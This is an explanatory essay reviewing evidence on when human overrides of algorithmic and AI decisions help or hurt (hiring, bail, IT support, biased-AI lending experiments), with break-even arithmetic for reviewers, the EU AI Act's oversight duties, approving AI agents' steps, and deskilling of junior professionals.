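Organisations let staff override algorithms partly because algorithms sometimes make absurd mistakes. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, in *Believing in Analytics*, describe pricing software that tracked competitors' prices and drove the price of a textbook up to $23 million. Almost anyone would catch that mistake, but most overrides concern less obvious cases, such as whether to hire an applicant with a mediocre test score. In those cases, the person may have information that the algorithm lacks, or may be wrong.

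In large studies of hiring and bail, overriding the algorithm made results worse on average, although a few judges did better than the algorithm. Staff might still override algorithms more wisely than people do in laboratories, because they know their cases and have to live with the results. Evidence from workplaces is harder to collect than evidence from laboratories. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* counts only eight field experiments and four uses of observational data among the 39 papers in a collection from the journal *Management Science*.

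### Do overrides improve results?

In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 firms hiring for the same kind of low-skilled service job, similar to data entry or call-centre work. Applicants filled in an online questionnaire about their skills and personality, and an algorithm rated them green, yellow or red. The firms encouraged managers to use the ratings but let them hire whomever they preferred. The data cover about 400,000 applicants, 91,000 hires and 445 managers.

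The researchers judged hires mainly by how long they stayed. Half of those who left did so within 99 days, after the firms had paid for several weeks of training. Once a site introduced the test, its new hires stayed about 25% longer, so the ratings contained useful information.

Hoffman and colleagues measured overrides by counting how often a manager hired someone over a better-rated applicant. Suppose five green, three yellow and two red applicants compete for two jobs, and the manager hires one green and one yellow. She has passed over four greens for the yellow, which makes four exceptions. The maximum is 16, because hiring both reds would have meant passing over eight better-rated applicants for each. Her exception rate is therefore 4/16, or 25%. The average rate in the data was 22%.

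A manager may make an exception because an interview revealed something the test missed, or because she misjudges people or favours applicants who resemble her. Hoffman and colleagues found that, among managers at the same site, those who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. This is the opposite of what we would expect if managers made exceptions only when they had better information. Where firms recorded output per hour, the researchers found no sign that these workers made up for leaving sooner by working faster.

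The main weakness is that the data record hires but not job offers. A manager who hires a yellow applicant because all the green ones declined her offers will appear to have overruled the test. The finding also describes a general tendency, so some decisions to overrule the test may well have been good.

Bail decisions are harder to evaluate because nobody can observe what a detained person would have done if released. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, examined 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large American city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing court or being rearrested before trial, and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 18% of its recommendations. They detained 12% of those it recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

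A judge may override the algorithm only because she is stricter or more lenient, so the researchers compared the two at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they asked what would have happened if the algorithm had released the 80% it scored as safest. This required estimating what detained defendants would have done if released. The court assigned cases almost at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. The researchers could therefore measure how misconduct varied with the release rate and extrapolate to a rate of 100%.

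At the same release rate, misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than it would have been under the algorithm. About 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and about 69% did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random.

It seems hard to believe that most judges could do worse than chance, but the published averages show how this could happen. The judges released 83% of defendants, of whom 15.9% missed court or were arrested again. The researchers estimate that the rate would have been 14.7% if everyone had gone free. For both figures to be right, the rate among the 17% who stayed in jail would have to be

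(14.7 − 0.83 × 15.9) / 0.17 ≈ 9%

The people the judges detained were therefore safer, on average, than those they released. But given the margin of error on the 14.7%, the 9% could be as high as 20%, in which case the judges as a group chose slightly better than chance. The gap between the judges and the algorithm is more certain, at about 1.4 to 3.4 points.

Releasing everyone would also have led to more misconduct in total, despite the lower rate. Out of every 100 defendants, about 13 missed court or were arrested again under the judges' decisions, compared with an estimated 15 if all had been released. The judges prevented one or two such cases by jailing 17 people.

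### Who overrides well?

Some judges were consistently better than others. After the researchers allowed for chance, judges' performance in the first half of their cases had a correlation of 0.64 with their performance in the second half. Years of experience did not predict which judges were in the better group, and neither did sex, race, political party, having a law degree, past work as a prosecutor or how often they overrode the algorithm.

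The only clear predictor was a past career in law enforcement, which made a judge about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group. This could be a fluke, because the researchers tested eight characteristics.

The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They seem to have differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, and the worse judges on demographic factors such as race. Recent events also swayed the worse judges more. After someone on pretrial release was arrested for serious violence, the worse judges detained more low-risk defendants, with no detectable fall in misconduct.

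The algorithm added up points for a few facts, such as prior convictions and age at first arrest. An AI system that could read the whole case file would leave judges with less information that only they have, whether they use it well or badly.

Allen and Choudhury (2022), in *Algorithm-Augmented Work and Domain Experience*, found that experience mattered, but that more was not always better. They studied 153 IT support workers at a large Indian technology company, who each had four hours to resolve eight support tickets. Most workers handled four tickets with their usual manual system and nearly identical versions of them with a new algorithm. The algorithm compared a ticket's text with about 7,000 sets of instructions and listed the most likely matches. The worker could choose one, check its settings and run it, or hand the ticket back to be solved manually later.

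On average, the algorithm made no clear difference. Workers resolved 70% of tickets with it and 68% without it. But the effect varied greatly with workers' experience. The table shows the change in the share of tickets resolved, in percentage points.

| Years of IT experience | Workers | Effect of the algorithm, all tickets | Effect, first-time tickets only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 | 45 | −21 | −29 |
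| Over 3, up to 6 | 44 | +16 | −1 |
| Over 6, up to 9 | 26 | +20 | +21 |
| Over 9 | 38 | −5 | +5 |

Allen and Choudhury explain this curve by two opposing effects of experience. It improves people's ability to judge the algorithm's advice but also makes them more reluctant to take it. Ability grows quickly in the first few years and then levels off, while reluctance continues to grow. An algorithm should therefore help most in mid-career, when people know enough to use its advice but aren't yet very reluctant to accept it.

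The workers' behaviour offers some support for this account. The least experienced tended to hand back difficult tickets, which took their colleagues about nine minutes longer to resolve than the ones they attempted. The most experienced handed back easy and difficult tickets alike, which suggests difficulty was not their reason. When workers attempted a ticket with the algorithm, the more experienced were more likely to resolve it.

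In interviews, inexperienced workers said they had not known what to do with some tickets. Senior workers worried that running the wrong instructions could bring down a server or disturb connected systems, and felt they would be responsible. The algorithm gave them little information, identifying each solution only by a short label. Allen and Choudhury suggest that experienced workers would be less reluctant to use a more transparent tool.

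The curve is less certain than the explanation suggests. The last column leaves out tickets that workers had already seen in the other system, which might have been easier the second time. Without those tickets, the gain for workers with four to six years of experience disappears, so only the 26 workers in the next group benefit clearly in both columns. The algorithm did not clearly harm the most experienced group in either column. The scoring also penalised cautious workers, because the experiment counted a ticket they handed back as a failure, whereas at work someone would presumably have solved it later.

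Even so, the workers as a whole overrode the algorithm too often. Its top suggestion was right for 90% of tickets, but workers chose the right instructions for only 80%. For every 100 tickets, they corrected about 4 wrong suggestions and rejected about 14 right ones, mostly by handing the ticket back. Nobody had told them how accurate the algorithm was, and inexperienced workers might have followed it more if they had known.

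### Does a better algorithm make people check less?

Whether people catch errors also depends on how hard they look. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, offers a mathematical model in which a more accurate AI can lead to worse decisions. In a simplified version, a loan officer always makes the right decision if she studies the file, but she thinks this is worth the effort only if the program has more than a 20% chance of being wrong. If the program is right 75% of the time, she studies every file and makes no mistakes. If the bank replaces it with one that is right 85% of the time, she stops studying files and makes mistakes in 15% of cases. She is better off by her own reckoning, but the bank gets worse decisions.

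Dell'Acqua tested the idea with 181 freelance recruiters, hired at their usual rates. Each screened 44 job applications to select candidates whose mathematical ability was above a certain level. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's numeracy, so he knew the right answers. Some recruiters worked without AI, and the others received recommendations from one of three systems and learned roughly how accurate it was. The table covers the last 32 applications, after a practice period, and leaves out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

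| | No AI | AI right 75% of the time | AI right 85% of the time | AI always right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |
| Correct decisions | 72% | 75% | 74% | 85% |

Recruiters with the 75% AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% AI, which supports the idea that people make less effort when they have a better AI. But the recruiters with the 75% AI did not clearly click on more parts of the application, and those with the 85% AI spent about as long as those with no AI.

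The evidence that the better AI led to worse decisions is weak. The difference of one percentage point in correct decisions could easily be due to chance (p = 0.52). Recruiters with the 75% AI did better on a ten-point score that combined each decision with the recruiter's confidence in it, but that result was borderline (p = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the analysis).

The two groups seem to have reached similar accuracy in different ways. Going by the averages in the table, per 100 applications, recruiters with the 75% AI accepted only about 1 of its 25 wrong recommendations but rejected about 23 of its 75 right ones. Those with the 85% AI accepted about 7 of its 15 wrong recommendations and rejected about 18 of its 85 right ones. These figures are rough, and people who were right only 72% of the time on their own are unlikely to have caught nearly every mistake. The better AI's mistakes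 may also have been harder to spot, so the recruiters who missed them weren't necessarily careless.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, objects that the recruiters with the 85% AI would have been right 85% of the time, instead of 74%, if they had always followed it. By that standard they overrode it too much, and paying more attention would have helped only if it had also made them better at spotting its mistakes. He also notes that the instructions said the better AI had made "a few" mistakes and the worse one "some", so the recruiters may have been responding to the wording rather than the percentages.

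Dell'Acqua concludes that experienced recruiters drove the results. Compared with working without AI, recruiters who reported considerable experience gained 3 percentage points from the 75%-accurate AI and 11 from the perfect one, while the others gained 0.4 and 17 points. This resembles the reluctance of the senior IT workers, but judging by the published margins of error, both differences between the groups could be due to chance.

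### Why seniority is neither age nor skill

Senior staff differ from junior staff in several ways besides age and skill. If a bank's senior loan officers override its lending algorithm more often than its junior ones do, it doesn't follow that older people distrust algorithms or that skilled people need them less.

Senior and junior staff often handle different cases. At the Indian company, higher-ranking staff usually handled the harder tickets and those that needed special permissions. In a hypothetical example, all of the bank's officers override the program on 5% of routine applications and 30% of complex ones. If complex applications make up 10% of junior officers' work and 60% of senior officers' work, the juniors will override 7.5% of recommendations and the seniors 20%, although both groups treat each type of application the same way. Allen and Choudhury largely avoided this problem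 by comparing each worker's results on the same problems with and without the algorithm. They also found the curve among middle-ranking workers alone.

Differences between senior and junior staff can reflect who leaves as well as what people learn. Suppose half of a bank's new officers override an algorithm well, half override it badly, and nobody ever improves. If 5% of the good overriders and 15% of the bad ones leave each year, good overriders will make up 75% of those who remain after ten years. The bank might conclude that officers learn when to override with experience, even though it had only lost more of the bad ones. If the bank instead promoted its best officers out of the job, those who remained would seem to get worse with experience.

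Rank also brings accountability, which can change how people use advice without changing their skill. American bail judges who face elections, for example, come under public scrutiny for a short time. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that these judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain people just before standing for re-election, then returned to their usual practice shortly afterwards. Rates of misconduct changed little, so the scrutiny altered the judges' behaviour without making their use of the algorithm more effective.

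Accountability made these judges follow the algorithm more, whereas the senior IT workers gave accountability as a reason for following the algorithm less. This may be because the two groups risk blame for different decisions. An IT worker who runs the algorithm's instructions is responsible if a server crashes, so solving the ticket manually seems safer. A judge who releases a defendant against the algorithm's advice has no excuse if that person commits a crime.

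In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared bail cases in which judges did and did not receive recommendations. In borderline cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40%. Albright interprets this to mean that recommendations change the consequences judges face for certain decisions, for instance by making them less liable for mistakes.

None of this reveals much about age. The workers in the IT experiment were all between 23 and 35, and the company did not give the researchers exact ages. Even the most experienced workers were young, so their reluctance isn't evidence of how people of 60 use algorithms. Where most people enter an occupation at about the same age, age and experience rise together, so comparing older and younger staff can't separate their effects.

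### What data would separate them?

An employer would need to record every recommendation, including those staff followed, along with the facts of the case, the person's decision and the eventual result. It would also need each person's year of birth, years in the occupation, rank and accuracy without the algorithm. It would have to keep the records of people who leave, because those who stay may differ from them.

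Career changers are especially useful for separating age from experience. If 50-year-old officers who joined the bank two years ago override the program as often as those who joined at 25, experience probably matters little. If officers with two years of experience override it equally often at 27 and at 50, age probably matters little. Career changers may differ from their colleagues in other ways, so the bank should compare people who are similarly accurate without the program.

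Promotions can help isolate the effect of rank. An officer's authority and accountability may change overnight, while her age and skill stay almost the same. If she still receives the same kinds of applications but starts overriding the program more often the following week, her new position is a likely cause. Assigning applications to officers at random, as the court nearly did with its judges, would remove the remaining differences in cases.

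The bank also needs to know whether the overrides were right, including those that stopped a loan. It could find out by following the program's recommendation in a small random sample of the cases where an officer wanted to override it. It would lose some money on bad loans but learn which officers' overrides were worth having.

Firms can also study overrides through field experiments. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports one at a car-parts retailer. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues used two at the online retailer Zalando, where algorithms price the vast majority of products and managers can intervene. Such experiments measure the value of overrides more directly than comparing managers who make many with those who make few. To explain who overrides well, researchers would also have to record age,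 experience and rank separately.

None of the results above concerns executives. The managers in the hiring study were recruiters, who were unlikely to supervise the people they hired. Executives would be difficult to study in the same way, because the researchers needed thousands of similar decisions with countable results. A chief executive might approve a handful of acquisitions, each different from the last, and leave before anyone knows whether they paid off. Executives have the most authority to overrule an AI system, but the evidence from recruiters, judges and IT workers can't show how often executives use that authority or whether they are right to.

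## Where does human oversight hold up as AI takes on more decisions?

Letting staff override an algorithm improves decisions only if they correct more errors than they create. That depends on the algorithm's accuracy as well as the staff's skill, so a reviewer who helps today may make decisions worse after the algorithm is upgraded, even if she works as she did before.

### When a reviewer adds accuracy

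Suppose the bank's program grants or refuses each loan and an officer reviews every decision. Let a be the share of the program's decisions that are right, c the share of its wrong decisions that she catches, and f the share of its right decisions that she wrongly overrides. With only two possible answers, overriding a wrong one always gives the right one. Review therefore adds c(1 − a) right decisions and removes f·a, so it raises accuracy only if

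c(1 − a) > f·a

or, rearranged, if a is below c / (c + f). The table shows the results for an officer who catches 60% of errors and wrongly overrides 5% of right decisions.

| Program's accuracy | Errors caught per 1,000 decisions | Right decisions overturned | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 120 | 40 | +8.0 points |
| 90% | 60 | 45 | +1.5 points |
| 98% | 12 | 49 | −3.7 points |

Her break-even point is 0.6 / 0.65, or about 92%. Above that, the program makes so few errors that her own mistakes outnumber her corrections. Other reviewers have different break-even points:

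| Reviewer | c | f | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The officer above | 60% | 5% | 92% |
| Better at spotting errors | 80% | 5% | 94% |
| Overrides fewer right decisions | 60% | 2% | 97% |
| Overrides more of everything | 70% | 10% | 88% |

When a program is accurate, avoiding wrongful overrides matters more than catching extra errors. Even an officer who caught every error but overrode 5% of the program's correct decisions would lower accuracy if the program was right more than about 95% of the time.

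Expertise can help people reject more of an AI's wrong answers, as it seems to among radiologists. Reluctance to take advice makes people reject more of the right answers too, which does more harm than good when the AI is accurate. The tutors, for example, rejected more of the AI's answers than the online participants did, both wrong and right. The AI was right 80% of the time, and for both groups the break-even point, above which rejecting its answers hurts more than it helps, was below 65%.

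Age and generation matter for oversight only if they change c or f, and few experiments on age measured c and f separately. The map task did, and in it older adults coped with a wrong table as well as younger adults.

A reviewer could avoid lowering accuracy by overriding less as the program improves. The officer's figures correspond to a d′ of 1.9, which is far better discrimination than in most of the experiments described earlier. If she kept that skill and the program were right 98% of the time, she would have to override very rarely to maximize accuracy. She would catch only about 14% of the program's errors and overturn about 0.1% of its right decisions, which would raise accuracy by 0.14 percentage points.

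In practice, c may fall as the program improves. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on controlling AI output where errors have severe consequences, notes that human inspectors are especially likely to miss rare targets. It also cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which supervisors need higher pay to stay vigilant as AI becomes more accurate. Even motivated reviewers have limited time, and better AI may bring them more work. In the paper's hypothetical example, AI triples the number of applications to an agency while better screening halves the agency's error rate, so the agency approves one and a half times as many harmful applications as before.

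### When errors have unequal costs

Accuracy counts all errors equally, but a bad loan might cost the bank $10,000 and a lost good customer only $1,000. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, a 2026 study of when an AI should pass cases to a person, uses the fact that the program's answer determines which error is possible. A wrong approval is a bad loan, and a wrong refusal is a lost customer. If the program is right in 98% of both its approvals and its refusals, the same officer has very different effects on the two:

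| Per 1,000 decisions reviewed | Approvals | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Saved by catching 12 errors | $120,000 | $12,000 |
| Lost by overturning 49 right decisions | $49,000 | $490,000 |
| Net effect | +$71,000 | −$478,000 |

Reviewing approvals leads to 37 more wrong decisions but still saves money. For this officer and program, review saves money, before counting her time, if a missed error costs more than about 4.1 times as much as a wrongful override. That threshold is the ratio of wrongful overrides to errors caught, f·a / [c(1 − a)].

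Which cases people should review depends on whose losses are counted. By the bank's calculation, nobody should review refusals, but an applicant who is wrongly refused a mortgage may lose far more than $1,000, and including that loss could reverse the result.

### People and AI compared with either alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis, found the pattern that the break-even condition predicts. It pooled 370 effects from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023, measured in Hedges' g, which is Cohen's d corrected for small samples. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.23). The combination beat both when people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). A human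 made the final decision in over 95% of the systems.

Two tasks from one of the experiments show the contrast:

| Accuracy | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The AI was 73% accurate in both tasks. For accuracy on the bird pictures to reach 90%, people must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors per 100 pictures (63%) and wrongly changed no more than 14% of its correct answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the AI.

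The comparison with the better performer is slightly too strict. Researchers use the same noisy results to decide which performer is better, so luck tends to inflate the winner's score.

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. They report 1,955 effects from 420 papers, nearly all of them new. As before, people with AI did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, people or AI (−0.35), though only 171 effects allowed the second comparison. Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, but this analysis was exploratory, and the tasks that researchers chose to divide may have suited AI better.

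### Professionals overseeing a biased AI

These averages cover accuracy, speed and quality, but lawmakers often want human oversight to prevent discrimination. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment with 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to test whether it does (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*).

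The researchers recruited 528 people to act as applicants. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes. In a separate game, they received a loan of 100 tokens, which grew to 300, and decided how much to repay. Each professional then saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of the applicants they chose had done.

Some professionals decided alone. Others saw grades from a "generic" AI, which took gender and nationality into account and favoured men and Germans, or from a "fair" AI, which ignored both. The researchers told those who saw grades which AI they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

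| | Result of applicants chosen | Result of applicants the AI recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Lending, no AI (tokens repaid) | 109 | – |
| Lending, generic AI | 110 | 120 |
| Lending, fair AI | 107 | 115 |
| Hiring, no AI (sums solved) | 59 | – |
| Hiring, generic AI | 60 | 65 |
| Hiring, fair AI | 60 | 61 |

Without AI, the professionals did no better than chance, and AI did not help them. Even when the AI strongly favored one applicant, they chose that person only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They followed the fair AI no more often than the generic one.

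The professionals overrode nearly half of all the AI recommendations, good and bad alike, which was a poor safeguard and did not remove the bias. Professionals without AI somewhat favoured women. According to the conference paper on the experiment, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, this preference disappeared with the fair AI and became a preference for men with the generic AI, which also made professionals less likely to choose Italians. The full report is less consistent, and one passage describes gender discrimination as lower with both systems.

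The paper attributes the overrides to algorithm aversion. But no group received the same advice from a person, so the professionals may have been ignoring advice in general. The AI's advantage may also be exaggerated, because the researchers trained it on the same applicants the professionals judged, without a separate test set.

The professionals' pay depended on repayments and sums but not on fairness, and the generic AI recommended the better performers, so the professionals had a financial reason to accept its bias. Their jobs may put them in a similar position. Most of the 13 interviewed afterwards put their employer's interests before their own views of fairness, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI.

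### What EU law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring and lending. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, interpret their output, override it and stop the system. Providers must also help overseers stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a system's output. Under Article 26, organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority" and give them support.

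According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), these duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to standalone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products. The first of them had been due in August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and national supervision. It also softens a separate duty on AI literacy, so that organisations must take measures to help their staff learn about AI but no longer have to ensure that staff understand it well enough.

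The evidence gives little reason to think that awareness of automation bias will help much on its own. A warning about it may make people suspicious of every recommendation, which raises f as well as c. The French pupils' workshop may have made them suspicious of all the suggested questions in this way. Article 14 also covers only one of the two errors, over-reliance. A warning about over-reliance would not have helped the professionals in the hiring and lending experiment, who would have earned more by overriding less.

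*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, objects that the Act gives providers the duty to make people aware of automation bias and neglects its other causes, such as a system's design and the setting in which people use it. That duty is also hard to enforce. Money and feedback helped people reject a chatbot's wrong answers, but the tasks were puzzles they could check themselves.

Tools meant to help people interpret an AI's output can also mislead them. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* had 240 people judge used-car prices with an AI that combined an assessment of the photographs with one of the written specifications. People followed the AI more when they were shown that the two assessments agreed, but seeing a disagreement did not change how much they followed it. The researchers had deliberately made the AI right 75% of the time whether or not the assessments agreed. In a real system,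 agreement may be a useful sign of accuracy, but people would need to learn how much to rely on it.

Human overseers should be competent, but years of service and rank are poor measures of competence. They also need authority, which an officer may have formally but not in practice. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that where managers measure staff by throughput, overriding the system should not harm an employee's career. If a bank counts how many files an officer closes each day, every override she has to explain counts against her.

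Article 14 of the EU AI Act has a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely, for example from their faces. With some exceptions for police and border control, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each reviewer catches 60% of false matches and wrongly rejects 5% of true ones, and their errors are unrelated, together they catch 84% and wrongly reject almost 10%. Two reviewers therefore prevent more errors than they cause only if fewer than 90% of the system's matches are correct, compared with 92% for one reviewer, so the rule makes sense only because a false match can do much more harm than a missed one. The second reviewer adds much less if she can see what the first decided.

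Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people can oversee a system effectively but does not require a test of whether they do. Walter (2023), in a policy brief written while the Act was still a proposal, recommended such tests and argued that nobody should rely on oversight that fails them. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* makes the same case. It reports an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. It also gives examples of successful oversight, such as British child welfare workers who corrected an algorithm's mistakes.

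### Ways to organise review

An organisation can also change which cases its reviewers see. Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, propose two thresholds for the system's confidence score. The system decides cases that score above the upper threshold or below the lower one, and passes those in between to a person.

Suppose the bank's program makes 20 errors in 1,000 decisions, and 15 of them fall among the 100 cases it is least sure about. If the officer reviews only those 100, she catches 9 errors and overturns about 4 correct decisions, so accuracy rises by about half a percentage point. Reviewing the other 900 would catch 3 more errors but overturn about 45 correct decisions. Muric and Minton also find diminishing returns as people review more cases. But if she reviews only the 100, nobody checks the 5 errors the program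 was confident about.

People are not always more accurate than the AI on "uncertain" cases, so passing these cases to a person who decides them from scratch improves results only if she is. In the environmental-data case study in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, the reviewer needed to be about 93% accurate before passing cases to her improved the results.

People may also need help most where the AI's help is worst. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested people on 122 questions about which an AI had low confidence. Seeing the AI's two most likely answers raised people's accuracy by 17 points on the 46 questions the AI got right, but by only 5 points on the other 76, a gain that could be due to chance. The researchers warn of over-reliance, but the two figures imply a gain of about 10 points over all 122 questions, so hiding the AI's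 answers would have made people less accurate on average.

Asking reviewers to judge a case before they see the AI's answer protects their independence but takes more time. The evidence that it improves decisions is mixed. The trainee radiologists who had rated mammograms beforehand were hard to sway, but in the rearrest experiment the order made no clear difference. A stronger reason to do it is that it shows how accurate reviewers are without help.

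*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software security, recommends recording judgements in this way and planting errors to measure how many of them reviewers catch. It argues that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate "is not reviewing, whatever the process document says." Planting errors also means reviewers see errors more often, which may keep them alert.

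Such tests need enough cases to give a precise estimate. If an officer catches 30 of 50 planted errors, her true catch rate could be from about 46% to 74%. The bank also has to include decisions it knows are right, because a reviewer can catch every planted error by rejecting everything. It needs about 500 of these correct decisions to measure an f of 5% to within 2 points.

With these measurements, the bank can choose reviewers by their results instead of their rank. Suppose a senior officer catches 70% of the program's errors and wrongly overrides 12% of its right decisions, while a junior officer catches 60% and wrongly overrides 3%. If the program is right 95% of the time, the senior officer lowers accuracy by 7.9 percentage points and the junior officer raises it by 0.15. The junior officer is the better choice unless a missed error costs more than about 17 times as much as a wrongful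 override. To choose between them, the bank therefore needs to estimate both officers' error rates and the cost of each kind of error, which it can't learn from their job titles.

### Does oversight mainly shift blame?

A critic could still object that the main function of human oversight is to give an organisation somebody to blame. An officer who reviews 200 decisions a day from a program that is right 98% of the time will face about 4 errors a day. If she catches 60% of them, she will still sign off on about 350 errors a year, and the people who chose the program and set her workload can blame her for them.

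Such blame would be fairer under a condition that *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes, which is that it should be possible to trace a system's behaviour to a person who understood it and could influence it. An officer with a minute per file may lack both that understanding and that influence, while the manager who set the limit may have them.

There is little direct evidence on whom people blame when an overseer misses an AI's error. In the closest study, by Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), 166 people imagined being patients and watched a simulated ultrasound scan. They thought less of the technician when she made a mistake, even though the scan was corrected. Combined results from this and an earlier study showed that trust in the AI was much less sensitive to such mistakes. But the technician made the mistake herself, so she would deserve some of the blame anyway.

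Defenders of oversight argue that it serves purposes besides accuracy. *Better together*, an article on fairness in the AI Act, connects oversight with accountability and empathy, and cites two rulings in which the EU's highest court linked fairness to human intervention. A bank's program may predict loan defaults perfectly and still use facts about applicants that the bank has no right to use. A person might object to that use, which no measure of the program's accuracy would reveal.

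The hiring and lending experiment weakens this reply, because the professionals had their own preferences and did not correct the AI's bias when told about it. An organisation that wants overseers to keep decisions fair has to tell them what counts as unfair and reward them for stopping it. It also has to check for patterns across many decisions, because a reviewer comparing two applicants can't see that the program favours men overall.

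Defenders also point to unusual cases. HIIG, a German research institute that studied lending, considers human judgement indispensable in ambiguous ones. Systems can also fail suddenly, for example if a change in the bank's data feed cuts the program's accuracy from 98% to 60%. The officer who lowers accuracy by 3.7 points on a normal day would then raise it by 21. But if the bank had her review every decision just to guard against such failures, they would have to occur on about 15% of days for her to improve accuracy overall.

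A small daily sample would do better. If the officer checks 50 of the program's decisions each day, she will object to about 3 of them on a normal day and about 13 when the program is failing. She is wrong about most of the 3, but the increase is easy to notice, and the bank can then stop the program or review every decision. Someone who lowers accuracy by overriding individual decisions can therefore still be good at noticing that the system has broken.

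Appeals may be the strongest case for human review. Applicants who contest a refusal often have information the program lacks, for example that it has confused them with somebody else, so the program is likely to be wrong more often in these cases than in others. If it is right in only 70% of contested refusals, the officer's review adds 14.5 points. But some people who are wrongly refused won't appeal, and those who do may be more confident or better advised.

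### Approving an agent's actions

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from cases where a person receives a single piece of advice and then makes the final decision. The break-even condition also applies to an AI agent, but the values of c and f from these experiments may not.

Suppose an AI agent takes 50 steps to process a loan and gets each step right 99% of the time. If errors are independent, it completes only about 60% of loans without a mistake (0.99⁵⁰). An officer who reviews each step and wrongly stops 5% of the correct ones would interrupt 92% of the faultless loans at least once. To process 90% of the faultless loans without interruption, she could wrongly stop no more than about 1 correct step in 500. This helps explain why experienced users of Claude Code often stop approving each action.

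A wrongful stop usually does less harm here than in a loan decision. If the officer stops a good step, the agent can answer her question and carry on, so she loses a few minutes. But she has to spend those minutes again and again, and may start approving steps without reading them.

She could instead approve only the steps that are hard to undo, such as sending the offer or paying out the money. With three such steps per loan, she would needlessly interrupt only 14% of the faultless loans. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* similarly suggests that if a competent reviewer lacks the time to judge an action properly, the agent should be allowed to take it only within fixed limits, such as a maximum payment, rather than queue it for her approval.

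The bank could also have a second AI check the first. *Flow-by-Flow* objects that where a person remains accountable, somebody has to verify the checker too, and this eventually falls to a human reviewer with limited time. That reviewer could test the checker on a sample instead of repeating its work, but this would catch only errors the bank knows how to look for.

An agent's errors are also unlikely to be independent. If it misreads a payslip at step 3, the affordability calculation, the interest rate and the draft offer may all follow correctly from the wrong income. When the officer sees the offer at step 50, the figures all agree, and she will find the mistake only if she opens the payslip.

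## Will the next generation of professionals be able to check AI?

An officer who opens the payslip at step 50 probably does so because she used to assemble such files herself and remembers how often the income was wrong. A junior officer who has only approved an agent's files may not know where to look. The evidence so far shows no consistent difference between generations in deference to AI, but generation could still matter a great deal if people who train with AI never learn to do the work they are supposed to check.

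Cline (2026), in *Who learns to think like a lawyer*, describes this problem in law. An experienced lawyer can spot that an AI-written memo has missed a binding precedent because she once made such mistakes herself and somebody corrected her. A junior who reviews AI drafts from her first day never makes those mistakes. AI may also hide the resulting gap in her skills, because it seems to improve the weakest lawyers' work most. People may not notice the gap until she has to work without AI or train someone else.

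### Losing a skill, never gaining it and learning a wrong one

A loan officer who assessed loans well for 20 years may get out of practice once a program does most of the assessing. This loss, often called deskilling, affects people who trained before AI. A recruit who has always had the program may never acquire the skill. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) distinguishes the two problems because a skill that fails to form appears as slow improvement rather than decline.

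A recruit can also learn the wrong skill. Suppose the program overstates the risk of lending to seasonal workers, and she learns the job by studying its assessments. She will judge most applications well but repeat the program's mistake with seasonal workers. Practice might restore the older officer's skill, but more practice with the same program would reinforce the recruit's mistake. To correct it, she needs to see which borrowers repaid.

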